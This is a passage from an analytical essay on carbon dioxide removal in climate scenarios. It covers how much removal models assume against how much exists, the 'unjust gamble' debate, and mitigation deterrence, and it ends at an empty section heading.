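Total cost in these runs depended mainly on how much removal was available. Emmerling and colleagues found that making both BECCS and direct air capture available lowered the 2020 carbon price by almost two-thirds, averaged over all their runs, while BECCS alone made almost no difference to it. The best-known figure comes from the IPCC's 2014 assessment, which found that meeting a strict target without carbon capture and storage would raise costs by 138%, as Bellona's *Draft IPCC report urges timely climate mitigation action* (2014) reported. This figure overstates the value of removal alone, because the scenario excludes capture at fossil-fuel plants as well as BECCS. But it understates the difficulty of meeting the target without these technologies, because the average leaves out runs that found no solution.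 The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* from the same assessment notes that many models could not reach about 450 parts per million when such technologies were limited.

In these runs, each additional billion tonnes of annual removal capacity also raised peak warming by 0.006–0.009°C, because the extra capacity let the model cut emissions more slowly. At 20 billion tonnes a year, that comes to between 0.12°C and 0.18°C.

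### The modellers' defence

Modellers accused of recommending delay reply that their scenarios are conditional, and that other runs show what happens if BECCS does not work. Johansson and colleagues call their pathways illustrative and say they need not be "politically achievable or desirable". The defence has some force, because modellers produced nearly all the evidence above, and two of them, Detlef van Vuuren and Valentina Bosetti, co-wrote the paper on discounting.

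The other half of the defence is that removal saves money if it works. Van der Wijst, Hof and van Vuuren (2021), in *Costs of avoiding net negative emissions under a carbon budget*, included climate damage in the calculation and still found some overshoot attractive under a wide range of assumptions. With medium assumptions, avoiding net-negative emissions raised total costs to 2100 by 5–14%. By contrast, the UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* finds overshooting 1.5°C cheaper only if damage is very low, cutting emissions has no side benefits and the discount rate is high, a combination it describes as highly unlikely. The two disagree mostly about damage, and economists' estimates of damage are very uncertain. Van der Wijst and colleagues also find that avoiding net-negative emissions can become cheaper if some damage is irreversible.

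The extra 5–14% can also be read as the price of insurance, because a plan that keeps some carbon removal but avoids going net-negative does not depend on later generations undoing an overshoot. In the 2014 assessment, by contrast, ruling out carbon capture altogether more than doubled the cost. By the models' figures, using removal more as a backstop would have been fairly cheap.

This defence gives no guidance to a government that has to choose an emissions level for 2030 without knowing whether the condition will hold. In the runs by Strefler, Bauer and colleagues, emissions of 39 billion tonnes in 2030 are compatible with 2°C given 16 billion tonnes of annual removal, 31 billion given 8 billion, and 18 billion given 2 billion. A policymaker who adopts only the emissions level has a target that looks consistent with 2°C but no plan for the removal it depends on. The IPCC acknowledges that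 model results such as net-zero years and rates of emission cuts have guided many policy discussions. It also reports a debate over whether scenarios have become "performative", meaning that they help to bring about the futures they describe. Dyke and colleagues go further and blame the models for removing "the need for deep critical thinking".

The assumptions were often hard to see, which made it harder for users to judge how much to trust the scenarios. Emmerling and colleagues found almost no reference to the choice of discount rate in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, the report that did most to make net-zero dates a goal of policy. Energi og Klima's *Have we discounted our future?* reports that researchers test the simple cost-benefit models quite thoroughly against uncertain inputs, but that published tests of the large process-based models are hard to find. The early cuts did not happen,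 which has largely settled the choice between the three levels for 2030, and emissions are still close to the path that needs the most removal.

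## How much removal was assumed and how much exists

Between about 2014 and 2018, as climate policy came to rely on carbon removal, scenarios assumed billions of tonnes of it. In the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, scenarios with little or no overshoot removed 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. In 2017 the International Energy Agency published scenarios in which BECCS alone removed 2.7 billion tonnes a year by 2060 for a 2°C target, and 4.9 billion for a stricter one. Chatham House (2020), a British policy institute, compared these figures with the single BECCS project operating at commercial scale in 2019, an ethanol plant in Decatur, Illinois, that captured an estimated million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

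The claim that the world must durably remove about 10 billion tonnes a year by 2050 later became established in climate policy. In *How carbon dioxide removal lost its way*, Neumann (2026) traced this figure through about 50 sources to the IPCC's collections of scenarios. In those scenarios, the amount of removal varied with the ambition of near-term emission cuts, not with the temperature target. Scenarios with looser targets had higher emissions rather than less removal, which fits how cost-minimising models use removal. The figure is therefore partly a product of how the models work.

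### Four senses of "feasible"

Calling a billion tonnes of removal feasible may mean only that no physical law prevents it, or it may mean that someone could afford it, that the land and water exist, or that industry could build the plants in time. BECCS and direct air capture do well on different criteria. The first three rows below use ranges collected in *Costs and potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the 2026 report by Edwards and colleagues. The last row compares removal in 2025, from *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), with the median for 2030 in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues, 2026).

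| Sense | BECCS | Direct air capture |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | 0.5–11 billion tonnes a year by mid-century | No firm limit on capture; 0.5–40 billion tonnes a year, depending on clean energy and storage |
| Affordable | $75–300 a tonne now, perhaps $40–125 in the long run | $400–2,500 a tonne now, perhaps $100–600 at a scale of billions of tonnes |
| Sustainable for land and water | 0.1–0.9 billion tonnes a year from dedicated plantations | Little land, but 5–6% more world energy demand for each billion tonnes a year |
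| Buildable in time | 0.5 million tonnes in 2025; 20 million in the 2030 scenarios | 1,500 tonnes in 2025; 3 million in the 2030 scenarios |

Both methods need underground storage. In theory the world's rock formations could hold 10,000 billion tonnes or more, but Fuss and colleagues put the usable part at perhaps 1,000 billion. The 2026 scenarios with the fastest emission cuts have a median of 376 billion tonnes stored by 2100, though the highest total is 1,031 billion.

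A plant must also remove more CO2 than it emits, and whether it does depends on which emissions analysts count. All three BECCS plants that operated in 2025 were American ethanol plants. If analysts count only the emissions from capturing and burying the CO2, net removal at such a plant is 2–13% below the amount captured. If they also count clearing land, growing the crop and making the ethanol, the plant emits 1.68 tonnes for every tonne captured, according to one estimate reported by Smith and colleagues. Chatham House made a similar objection to the Decatur plant, which ran largely on natural gas and was a net emitter overall.

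Removal costs much more today than the older scenarios assumed. The low end of today's range for BECCS is about twice the $36 estimate from the 2018 study. Experience should make equipment cheaper, but Fuss and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether BECCS will get cheaper, because competition for plant material could raise its price. A study for the UK government estimates that in a pathway with very high overshoot, removal could account for 20–40% of all energy system costs from 2050, and concludes that this would likely be economically unsustainable.

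Land is the tightest limit on BECCS. Romm (2023) calculates that 2 to 3 billion tonnes a year would need an area the size of India. The table's range of 0.1–0.9 billion tonnes is for plantations that leave existing farmland for food and stay within environmental limits, including those on water and fertiliser. Crop residues and organic waste could supply some more. The Energy Agency's 4.9 billion is more than five times the top of the plantation range. The 2026 scenarios, whose modellers were asked to respect sustainability limits, still use 0.7–4.2 billion tonnes of BECCS in 2050.

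European governments are moving to subsidise another source of biomass, wood from existing forests. *Decades of increased emissions from forest-fuelled BECCS* tracks the carbon from forest to power station for several ways of sourcing the wood, and finds that this kind of BECCS is unlikely to produce negative emissions. Carbon Pulse's *Forest-based BECCS likely to raise emissions for decades* (2026) reports that any net removal could take up to 150 years. These results apply to forest wood, not to the fast-growing energy crops that most models assume.

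Direct air capture would instead compete for clean energy with electric cars and heat pumps.

In the 2026 scenarios, BECCS grows by a median of 25–37% a year between 2030 and 2040, and direct air capture by about 26%. Both start from 2030 levels far above today's. To reach those levels, BECCS would have to double every year from 2025, and direct air capture would have to grow 2,000-fold. If every plant now operating or under construction ran at full capacity, BECCS would reach 4.8 million tonnes in 2030 and direct air capture 0.55 million, about a quarter and a fifth of the scenario levels.

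### What the world removes now

People remove 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide each year, nearly all of it through new and regrowing forests. The total equals about 5% of gross emissions, and it has barely changed in size since the mid-2010s. It includes removal by forest that has grown back on abandoned farmland, often without any climate purpose. Smith and colleagues think the true figure is probably lower, because the models behind it leave out fires, droughts and other disturbances.

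Novel methods removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, or 0.002 billion. Biochar accounted for 1.46 million tonnes and BECCS for 0.51 million. The biochar figure overstates that year's removal, because two-thirds of it came from wood, and the trees had taken that carbon from the air in earlier years.

A direct air capture plant can capture far less carbon dioxide than its capacity. The previous edition of the report put removal by this method at 4,000 tonnes in 2023, the full capacity of Orca, a plant in Iceland that was then the only one running. Registry data later showed that Orca had captured much less, and the revised figures imply roughly 80 tonnes. By 2025, after a second, larger plant had opened, the total had reached 1,500 tonnes.

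Edwards and colleagues put the growth of novel removal at 40% a year, while Smith and colleagues give an average of 36% for 2020 to 2025. Growth has been slower lately, at about 21% a year between 2023 and 2025, as removal rose from 1.4 million to 2.04 million tonnes. Part of the slowdown was due to an unplanned stoppage at the Decatur plant, which stopped injecting for almost a year after operators detected fluid moving in the storage reservoir. Had it run throughout, growth would have been nearer 29%.

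In recent years, novel removal has grown by only about 20% as much as planned capacity implied. The first edition of the report, using company announcements, projected that novel removal could rise from 1 million tonnes in 2022 to over 11 million in 2025, but it reached 2 million. A large part of the shortfall came from one project, Summit Carbon Solutions, which planned to collect carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest and pipe it to North Dakota. Pipeline construction was suspended until 2028 because of local opposition.

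Companies have announced 42 million tonnes a year of carbon removal for 2030, while the scenarios with the fastest emission cuts need 70 million. Projects operating or under construction total 8.4 million. If only a fifth of the capacity still to come materialised, the total in 2030 would be a little over 3 million.

### Solar panels, electric cars and carbon capture

The same numbers can be read more hopefully. The scenarios need about 3.5 billion tonnes of novel removal in 2050. Reaching that from 2 million tonnes would take growth of about 35% a year for 25 years, slightly less than the average growth rate from 2020 to 2025. At the growth rate of the last two years, though, removal would reach only about 0.2 billion tonnes in 2050.

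Edwards and colleagues calculated how novel removal would grow if it followed the early growth of other industries. It would reach 1.1 billion tonnes a year in 2045 if it followed solar panels from 2004 onwards, and 3.4 billion in 2037 if it followed sales of electric cars. The rate required in the scenarios lies between these two, so it is very fast but has precedents. Experts have also been too pessimistic before, as the 2009 panel was about wind and solar.

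However, solar panels and electric cars are on the list because they succeeded. Carbon capture, on which both BECCS and direct air capture depend, has a much weaker record. Chatham House counted 18 large facilities capturing 40 million tonnes a year in 2019, up from 15 facilities and 28 million tonnes three years earlier. That is growth of about 13% a year, and only around a tenth of the gas went into dedicated geological storage. People also want cars and electricity, whereas removal, as Carbon Brief notes, generally has no natural market, so someone has to be obliged or persuaded to pay for it.

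### One buyer

Microsoft has so far bought 82% of the novel removal sold as credits, which are certificates that let the buyer count a tonne removed against its own emissions. Edwards and colleagues mention "recent adjustments to the pace of its procurement", and the Miami Herald (2026) reported in June that the company had paused its purchases. Microsoft still signed a contract that month for about 37,000 tonnes with the Indian company Alt Carbon, according to *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat* (Servan, 2026).

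According to *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante et réduit de 80 %* (Loupia, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, Microsoft's purchases of carbon removal credits had fallen by August to 80% below the same period a year earlier, while its spending on AI infrastructure reached $41 billion between April and June. If the cut applied evenly to novel credits and other buyers' purchases stayed the same, the market for novel credits would shrink by about two-thirds.

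Other companies, including Google, Anthropic and Salesforce, have stepped in on a smaller scale, pledging nearly $1 billion for future removal credits (Hale, 2026). At $200 a tonne, the money would buy about 5 million tonnes in total, while the scenarios need 70 million tonnes a year by 2030.

*Demonstration and upscaling* (2026) finds that the number and capacity of demonstration plants have grown dramatically, and that government support is strengthening in many countries but has weakened in the United States. The American government, previously a leader, has frozen or dismantled its programmes. Among the G20 countries, only the United Kingdom and Australia have set specific goals for expanding novel removal.

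### The removal gap

*The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between the carbon removal that countries have pledged and the median in scenarios that return warming to 1.5°C by 2100. Figures are in billions of tonnes a year, and the apparent mismatch in 2030 is due to rounding.

| Year | Pledged by countries | Needed in scenarios | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
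| 2035 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 2050 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

Lamb and colleagues present these as minimum figures. They compared the most ambitious version of each pledge with scenarios in which countries immediately start cutting emissions as fast as possible. Those scenarios reduce gross emissions by 38% between 2025 and 2035, which keeps the need for removal low. But real emissions are still growing, and the gap for 2030 is small only if cuts on this scale also happen.

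Countries pledge net reductions rather than tonnes of removal, so the researchers had to infer how much removal was pledged. Most of it depends on forests and soils. The European Union, for instance, aims for 310 million tonnes of net removal on land in 2030, about 50 million more than its recent average, but pests, drought, fires and heavier logging are weakening its forests. Countries can also abandon their pledges. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the researchers dropped its net-zero target from their calculation, which added about 0.7 billion tonnes to the gap in 2050.

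### What ten years of delay adds

Eight modelling teams also ran scenarios in which countries follow their current pledges until 2035, then cut emissions as fast as they can. Lamb and colleagues compare these with the scenarios in which rapid cuts start immediately. In both groups, warming returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The figures are medians across the models, so conventional and novel removal do not add up exactly to the total.

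| | Immediate cuts | Cuts delayed by ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Total removal, 2023–2100 (billion tonnes) | 841 | 1,005 |
| Conventional removal | 405 | 398 |
| Novel removal | 380 | 577 |
| Years above 1.5°C | 55 | 68 |

The delay adds 164 billion tonnes to the total, none of it from conventional removal, because the supply of land limits how much forests can take up. Novel removal, which makes up about a thousandth of all removal today, rises by half. Without those 577 billion tonnes of novel removal, warming at the end of the century would be roughly a quarter of a degree higher.

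The delayed scenarios use less carbon removal than the others until the middle of the century, with 7.0 billion tonnes a year in 2050 compared with 8.8 billion. By 2100 they need more, 23.6 billion tonnes a year compared with 15.3 billion. For the next 25 years, a government on the delayed path would therefore appear to depend less on carbon removal than one that had cut emissions immediately.

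## The argument that relying on future removal is an unjust gamble

Most of the removal in the delayed scenarios happens after 2050, so the people who choose the delay will mostly not be the ones who have to make up for it. In *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016), a two-page article in *Science*, two climate researchers called this kind of reliance on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

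1. Carbon removal may not work at the scale that scenarios assume.
2. If governments cut emissions more slowly because they expect removal, and removal then fails, the world is stuck with high warming.
3. The people who would suffer most from that warming did little to cause it and did not choose the risk.
4. Governments should therefore plan emission cuts as if removal will not work at scale.

Anderson and Peters supported researching, developing and possibly deploying carbon removal, as long as the plan for cutting emissions did not depend on it. They objected that scenarios had made removal a planning assumption instead of a backstop.

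### How likely removal is to fall short

The argument requires only a substantial chance that removal will fail. Anderson and Peters noted in 2016 that there was only one large BECCS plant, and that two decades of pilot projects had struggled to make carbon capture viable at power stations, even with uniform fuels like coal and gas. Many scenarios nevertheless assumed that BECCS would expand on a large scale by 2030. BECCS removed only about half a million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, so the evidence for the first premise is stronger now than it was in 2016.

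They also worried that removal could do serious harm even if it delivered every tonne expected of it. The scenarios typically assumed that BECCS would use one to two times the area of India. According to one study they cite, the effect on land species could be at least as bad as that of 2.8°C of warming.

Forty-six researchers, including Klaus Lackner, a pioneer of direct air capture, replied in *Science* a month later. *The promise of negative emissions* (Lackner, Aines and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that other climate measures also have risks and uncertainties. The alternative to removal has them too. Anderson and Peters's published response called for existing low-carbon technology to spread quickly and for "profound social and behavioral change by high-emitters", which has little precedent on the scale required.

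But a shortfall in emission cuts appears in the next year's emissions figures, in time for governments to respond, whereas a shortfall in removal may become certain only decades after the extra emissions it was meant to offset.

### What failure would cost

Anderson and Peters wrote that if removal worked as the models assumed, slower emissions cuts would probably lead to a small and temporary overshoot. If it failed, they expected rapid warming similar to the 4°C path people had feared before the Paris Agreement.

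The 2026 scenarios allow a rough check. Multiplying the novel removal they contain by the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives the extra warming in 2100 if none of that removal arrives:

*Immediate cuts:* 380 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.17°C

*Cuts delayed by ten years:* 577 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.26°C

Across the IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne, the first figure ranges from 0.10°C to 0.24°C and the second from 0.16°C to 0.36°C. If removal works, both groups of scenarios return to about 1.5°C by 2100, so warming at that date would be roughly as follows.

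| | Novel removal works | Novel removal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cuts | 1.5°C | 1.67°C |
| Cuts delayed by ten years | 1.5°C | 1.76°C |

Each missing 100 billion tonnes of CO2 removal adds about 0.045°C, so if half the novel removal arrived, the extra warming would be half as large as if none did. Total failure would leave warming near its peak, which is 1.7–1.8°C in the scenarios with immediate cuts.

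That is far below 4°C, which the world would approach only if the emission cuts failed as well. Even today's policies would lead to about 2.6°C by 2100, according to a United Nations report described in PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says* (2026). The highest of the new scenarios that climate modellers will use reaches 3.3°C, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*.

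Anderson and Peters considered scenarios with more at stake. Many of those included about as much removal as the whole remaining carbon budget for 2°C, which they put at 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes. If that removal didn't happen, warming would be between 0.27°C and 0.54°C higher. Their 4°C warning is better read as describing what happens if the prospect of removal weakens climate policy altogether.

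The table also shows how much of the harm comes from delay. If novel removal fails, warming is 0.17°C higher even if every government starts cutting emissions as fast as it can, because those scenarios also rely on novel removal to return to 1.5°C. Ten years of delay adds about 0.09°C more. The delay does some harm even if removal later works perfectly, since Gidden and colleagues find that it raises peak warming by about 0.15°C.

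The calculation leaves out several things that would make failure worse, including warming after 2100. Judging by the medians in Gidden and colleagues, net emissions in that year are about minus 6 billion tonnes with immediate cuts and minus 15 billion with delayed ones, while novel removal supplies 9 billion and 17 billion tonnes respectively. Without novel removal, emissions would still be 2 to 3 billion tonnes a year above net zero, and temperatures would keep rising by about 0.01°C a decade.

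The calculation also assumes that a failure of removal would leave the rest of the plan unaffected. BECCS is meant to supply energy as well as removal, so if it failed, something else would have to generate that energy, possibly with emissions. Fossil-fuel plants with carbon capture need the same pipelines and underground storage as BECCS and direct air capture, so a failure of storage would raise emissions from those plants too.

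A government that saw removal failing in the 2040s could still cut emissions faster than planned. The argument omits this response, which would make the loss smaller.

### What later cooling does not undo

A table of temperatures in 2100 also doesn't show how hot the world gets before then. *10 Years After the Paris Agreement* (Sundvor, 2026) reports that the lowest peak in updated scenarios is now about 1.7°C, with a 50% chance of staying below it. Climate Analytics (2025) reached the same figure for the most ambitious action it considered possible, and the most optimistic scenario in the United Nations report peaks at 1.8°C. *Updated IPCC emissions scenarios no longer limit warming to 1.5°C* (Smith, Sanderson and Sandstad, 2025) updated the IPCC's older scenarios with recent emissions and climate observations, and found that all of them overshoot 1.5°C.

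The philosopher Henry Shue's strongest objection, made in *Climate dreaming* (Shue, 2017), is that no removal method can "buy time" for slower emissions cuts, because removing carbon dioxide later cannot reverse changes that have become self-sustaining in the meantime.

His main example is Antarctica, where some ice sheets rest on land far below sea level and warm ocean water can melt them from the bottom edge. If the land slopes downward further inland, the water follows the slope and keeps melting ice, and scientists know of nothing that would stop it. Two studies in 2014 concluded that this process was probably already irreversible in West Antarctica and would raise the sea by about 3 metres over the coming centuries. Researchers later found warm water reaching the Totten Glacier in East Antarctica, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by at least another 3.5 metres, though its melting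 may not yet be irreversible.

Nobody could give the probability of that happening, but Shue argues that governments should act even without one when scientists understand how a catastrophe would occur, the conditions for it are building up, and prevention is affordable.

Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, estimate that every 100 years above 1.5°C commits the world to about 40 centimetres of extra sea-level rise by 2300, on top of roughly 80 centimetres that would occur without overshoot. At the high end of the uncertainty, the total rise could be about three times the central estimate. At 40 centimetres per century, the overshoots in the 2026 scenarios would add about 22 centimetres with immediate cuts and 27 with delayed ones. These two figures are rough, because Schleussner and colleagues warn that the relationship may not hold for overshoots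 longer or shorter than those they studied.

Thawing permafrost and warming peat would release more carbon dioxide and methane, but the estimated effect is small, about 0.02°C of extra warming by 2300 for each century of overshoot.

Local climates may not return to their earlier state either. Schleussner and colleagues compared overshoot with steady warming in two detailed climate models. In one, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled and then warmed again, as an ocean current that carries heat north weakened and slowly recovered. The effect was weaker in the other.

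*Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* (Meyer, Bentley and colleagues, 2022) modelled more than 30,000 species in a scenario that overshoots 2°C. Dangerous temperatures arrived suddenly for many of them and receded only gradually.

Shue's claim that removal cannot buy time is nevertheless too strong. *Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions* notes that model experiments suggest many aspects of climate change are largely reversible if warming does not cross certain thresholds. Schleussner and colleagues find that cooling by 0.03–0.04°C per decade after the peak would avoid about 40 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300, compared with holding the temperature at its peak. For Lenzi, the dispute depends on where the thresholds lie. If they are high enough, removal could bring temperatures down before the world reaches them.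 Nobody knows where they are, which is a reason to keep the peak low but also makes cooling afterwards valuable.

### Who carries the risk

Shue compares relying on future removal to betting with someone else's life. He imagines an offer of £750 to spin the cylinder of a six-shot revolver that holds one bullet and fire it at a sleeping person. The gambler collects the money if the gun does not go off, but the sleeper probably dies if it does. Only the gambler can gain from the bet, while the sleeper bears the risk. The prize is also small compared with the possible loss, and the sleeper has not agreed to the bet and could not be compensated for losing it.

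Shue thinks accepting the offer is wrong even if the gun does not fire, and he judges slower emission cuts the same way. People alive now save some effort and expense, while later generations may face a hotter climate or, if BECCS takes too much land and water, food shortages. They might even have to choose between the two. He considers it wrong to put them in that position.

Like the sleeper, people who are not yet born cannot consent to the bet. But the comparison is weaker because the sleeper would be safe if nobody bet, whereas later generations face climate change in any case. Lenzi points out that removal could make it less severe for them.

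Poor people can also gain from the gamble. Lenzi mentions that a short overshoot could let developing countries use cheap energy to end extreme poverty. Shue replies in *Mitigation gambles* (2018) that clean energy is quickly becoming competitive on price in countries such as India, and the growth of solar power since then supports him.

Some losses could also be compensated if today's savings went into the kind of fund for later removal that the models leave out.

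The injustice that Anderson and Peters describe is partly between rich and poor people alive today. In the 2026 scenarios with immediate cuts, warming peaks around 2050, within the lifetime of most people now under 50. Schleussner and colleagues expect many poorer countries to have little capacity to adapt then.

How unjust the bet is depends on how much of the work of cutting emissions it postpones, as Lenzi shows by comparing three of the standard futures that modellers use:

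- In the first, the world runs on fossil fuels for most of the century. Models can still bring warming back to 2°C, but only with removal on a scale that Lenzi finds incredible. Later generations would have to choose between attempting it and giving up the target.
- The second is a world of growing inequality, in which a powerful elite acts late. Its carbon price passes $2,000 a tonne by 2100, enough to raise food prices sevenfold, and the poor bear most of the cost.
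- In the third, countries cooperate and cut emissions early. They need much less removal, and for the 2°C target, forests grow by 63 million hectares.

All three of Lenzi's futures include carbon removal. He considers it an unjust gamble in the first and thinks it raises only minor concerns in the third. But the futures differ in much more than the timing of emission cuts, and some of the harm in the unequal world comes from the inequality itself.

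### Whether refusing removal is also a gamble

Lackner and colleagues objected mainly that the world had little hope of meeting the Paris goals without removal. They compared removal to a life-preserver, arguing that throwing one to a drowning person is not a gamble and is better than doing nothing, even though it may not save them. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a raging torrent with the promise of a rescue technology that did not yet exist.

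Each comparison fits a different set of emissions. Carbon dioxide already in the air is a danger whatever governments decide next, and for those tonnes removal is the life-preserver. For a tonne that a power station has yet to emit, the promise of removal is an invitation to jump. Al-Monitor's *UN says world must navigate reality of 1.5C overshoot* (2026) puts warming so far at about 1.4°C, so removal matters more than it did in 2016, but it is no safer to emit more in the expectation of removing it later.

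Refusing removal also puts people at risk. Callies and Moellendorf list five ways to deal with the gap between the 2°C limit and current policy. Governments can let warming exceed 2°C, shrink their economies, rely on conventional emission cuts alone, combine cuts with removal, or combine cuts, removal and methods of reflecting sunlight. Ruling out removal leaves the first three, each of which places risks on somebody. Shue accepts the general point in his lecture *Gambling with Their Climate*, where he argues that every decision about how fast to cut emissions also distributes risk between generations.

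Schleussner and colleagues estimate the risk of having no removal available. They ran an emissions path through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, all consistent with the IPCC's assessment of the uncertainties. The path reaches net zero around 2060 and, on the middle estimate, needs no net-negative emissions to hold warming close to 1.5°C. In the middle half of the runs, the net-negative emissions needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 ranged from none to 400 billion tonnes.

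They conclude that the world should prepare to remove several hundred billion tonnes in case the climate responds more strongly than expected. A generation that inherited no such capacity would have no way to deal with the extra warming. The 2001 papers on BECCS proposed removal as insurance against this risk. Plans that need large amounts of removal just to reach net zero leave little spare capacity for it.

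The world can therefore cut emissions on the assumption that removal will fail, while still building removal as if it will be needed. Lenzi similarly argues that any use of removal should depend on ambitious emission cuts, not replace them. Anderson and Peters write that if removal then works, the world can aim for a lower temperature.

Their conclusion is harder to apply to 1.5°C than to 2°C. Every current scenario that returns to 1.5°C by 2100 uses large amounts of removal, so a government that assumes there will be none has to give up that target. For 2°C, the advice still works if rapid cuts start now, because the calculation above puts warming without novel removal at about 1.7°C in 2100. After ten years of delay the margin is much smaller, since warming in some models then peaks at 2.0°C even with all the removal they include.

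## Whether the promise of removal delays emission cuts

The case against gambling on removal depends partly on the claim that governments and companies cut emissions more slowly because they expect someone to remove the carbon dioxide later. Climate researchers call this mitigation deterrence. If this deterrence does not happen, a failure of removal would still be a serious loss, but the promise of removal would not have made warming worse, because governments and companies would have cut emissions just as slowly without it.

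### Deterrence, moral hazard and obstruction

*Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) defines mitigation deterrence as the prospect that introducing or considering another climate intervention will reduce or delay emission cuts. Under this definition, deterrence can occur without bad faith, and it need not harm the climate, since the removal might arrive as promised.

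Many writers call this worry "moral hazard". *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to nineteenth-century insurance. As economists use it, people with insurance take less care in ways the insurer cannot see. For example, the owner of an insured building may decide not to pay for expensive fire protection. The comparison fits climate policy only partly, because a government that delays emission cuts passes the risk to later generations, who never agreed to insure it.

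Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, think "risk compensation" is often a better term than "moral hazard", because the same person gains the protection and takes the extra risk. For example, a driver may go faster after putting on a seat belt. This can be rational, since the seat belt works and arriving sooner is useful.

Deliberate obstruction is different because the obstructor wants to avoid emission cuts from the start and uses the technology as an argument. In 2008, while the US Congress was fighting over climate legislation, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich wrote an article promoting geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) as a reason to do less to cut emissions. Wagner's book *Geoengineering* mentions the article as evidence that the worry is well founded, then adds that this is "exactly what Gingrich would say". If Gingrich would have opposed the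 legislation anyway, geoengineering gave him a new argument but may have had no effect on emissions.

Every claim that the promise of removal deterred emission cuts depends on comparing actual cuts with those that would have happened without the promise, which nobody can observe. Slow cuts alone do not show deterrence, because emissions were already rising steeply before many governments planned on large-scale removal, and cheap coal, lobbying and the cost of replacing power stations would have slowed cuts in any case.

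The promise of removal could also have sped up emission cuts. McLaren suggests that hope of still meeting a carbon budget might encourage governments to act, or that research on direct air capture might make it cheaper to capture carbon dioxide at factories. He leaves these effects out of his estimate because he wants to know how bad deterrence could be.

### What happens in the models

Modellers can directly compare the same scenario with and without removal. McLaren describes a 2017 study of the European Union in which emissions had to fall to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. Without BECCS, emissions from buildings fell by 87% and those from industry by 78%. With BECCS removing about 0.8 billion tonnes a year, they fell by only 36% and 65%. Across buildings, industry and transport, emissions were almost 0.7 billion tonnes a year higher with BECCS than without it. Nearly 90% of the carbon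 removal therefore replaced emission cuts.

McLaren puts the typical share at 70%, based on several global studies. He then estimates how much carbon dioxide could end up in the air by 2100 because of three kinds of deterrence.

| Kind of deterrence | How it raises emissions | Estimate (billion tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | Plans use removal in place of emission cuts, and the removal never arrives | 180–840 |
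| Rebounds | Removal projects cause new emissions, for example when companies use captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil | 90–490 |
| Imagined offsets | Many people postpone cuts because each expects to benefit from the same removal | 670–1,090 |

He illustrates imagined offsets with volunteers who plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees may each feel free to emit 100 tonnes, although at most one of them is right.

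The total comes to 1,360–2,000 billion tonnes. The upper ends of the ranges do not sum to the upper total because McLaren assumes that plans with more removal leave fewer cuts to postpone through imagined offsets. At the IPCC's best estimate of warming per tonne, the total would add 0.6–0.9°C. McLaren's headline figure of up to 1.4°C is based on a much higher estimate of warming per tonne.

These numbers are estimates of what is at stake, not measurements of deterrence. For imagined offsets, McLaren starts with about 2,000 billion tonnes of emission cuts that would each cost more than $100 a tonne, subtracts the remaining carbon budget and the planned removal, and counts everything left as postponed. The result estimates how many cuts are expensive enough to be tempting to postpone. Leaving out imagined offsets halves his central estimate of the extra warming, from 0.73°C to 0.37°C, and the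 lower figure still assumes that removal fails completely. McLaren calls the total a "plausible worst case".

In *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021) varied a model's assumptions about whether carbon removal would be available. They used a 5% discount rate and a carbon budget that gives a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.75°C. Emissions in 2030 were 29 billion tonnes when the model assumed removal was certain to be available, compared with 12 billion when it assumed there would certainly be none.

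Grant and colleagues then gave removal a one in five chance of failing and made the model choose its emissions for the 2020s before it found out. A calculation like this could have kept BECCS as a backstop. The model again emitted about 12 billion tonnes in 2030, as if removal were sure to fail. They explain that if removal failed after a decade of slow cuts, the model could not meet the 1.75°C limit at any price, so even a small chance of failure justified cutting fast. The model could still meet the 2°C limit if removal failed, though at a higher cost, so uncertainty mattered less. Across their runs, the one in five chance of failure led the model to cut an extra 3–17 billion tonnes in 2030.

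In another run, planners assumed each decade that removal would arrive within ten years, and each time it did not. Emissions exceeded the budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, and warming passed the limit by about 0.3°C.

If planners had cut emissions quickly in the 2020s without relying on removal, and removal then worked, they could relax the cuts, in which case fossil fuel use could stay level for about 40 years. Or they could continue the cuts and treat removal as extra. The second option removed a further 825 billion tonnes and brought warming down to about 1.2°C by 2100, at a total cost only 20% higher than meeting the 1.75°C limit without removal.

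Models are good at showing what a cost-minimising planner would do, but governments are not such planners. Emissions are now about 40 billion tonnes a year and still growing, well above the model's 29 billion for 2030 when removal was assumed to be certain. A rational response to removal could therefore explain the difference between 12 and 29 billion tonnes, but not the rest. If removal contributed to the rest, it did so by giving governments an excuse to delay, which a cost-minimising model does not represent.

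### What surveys and games find

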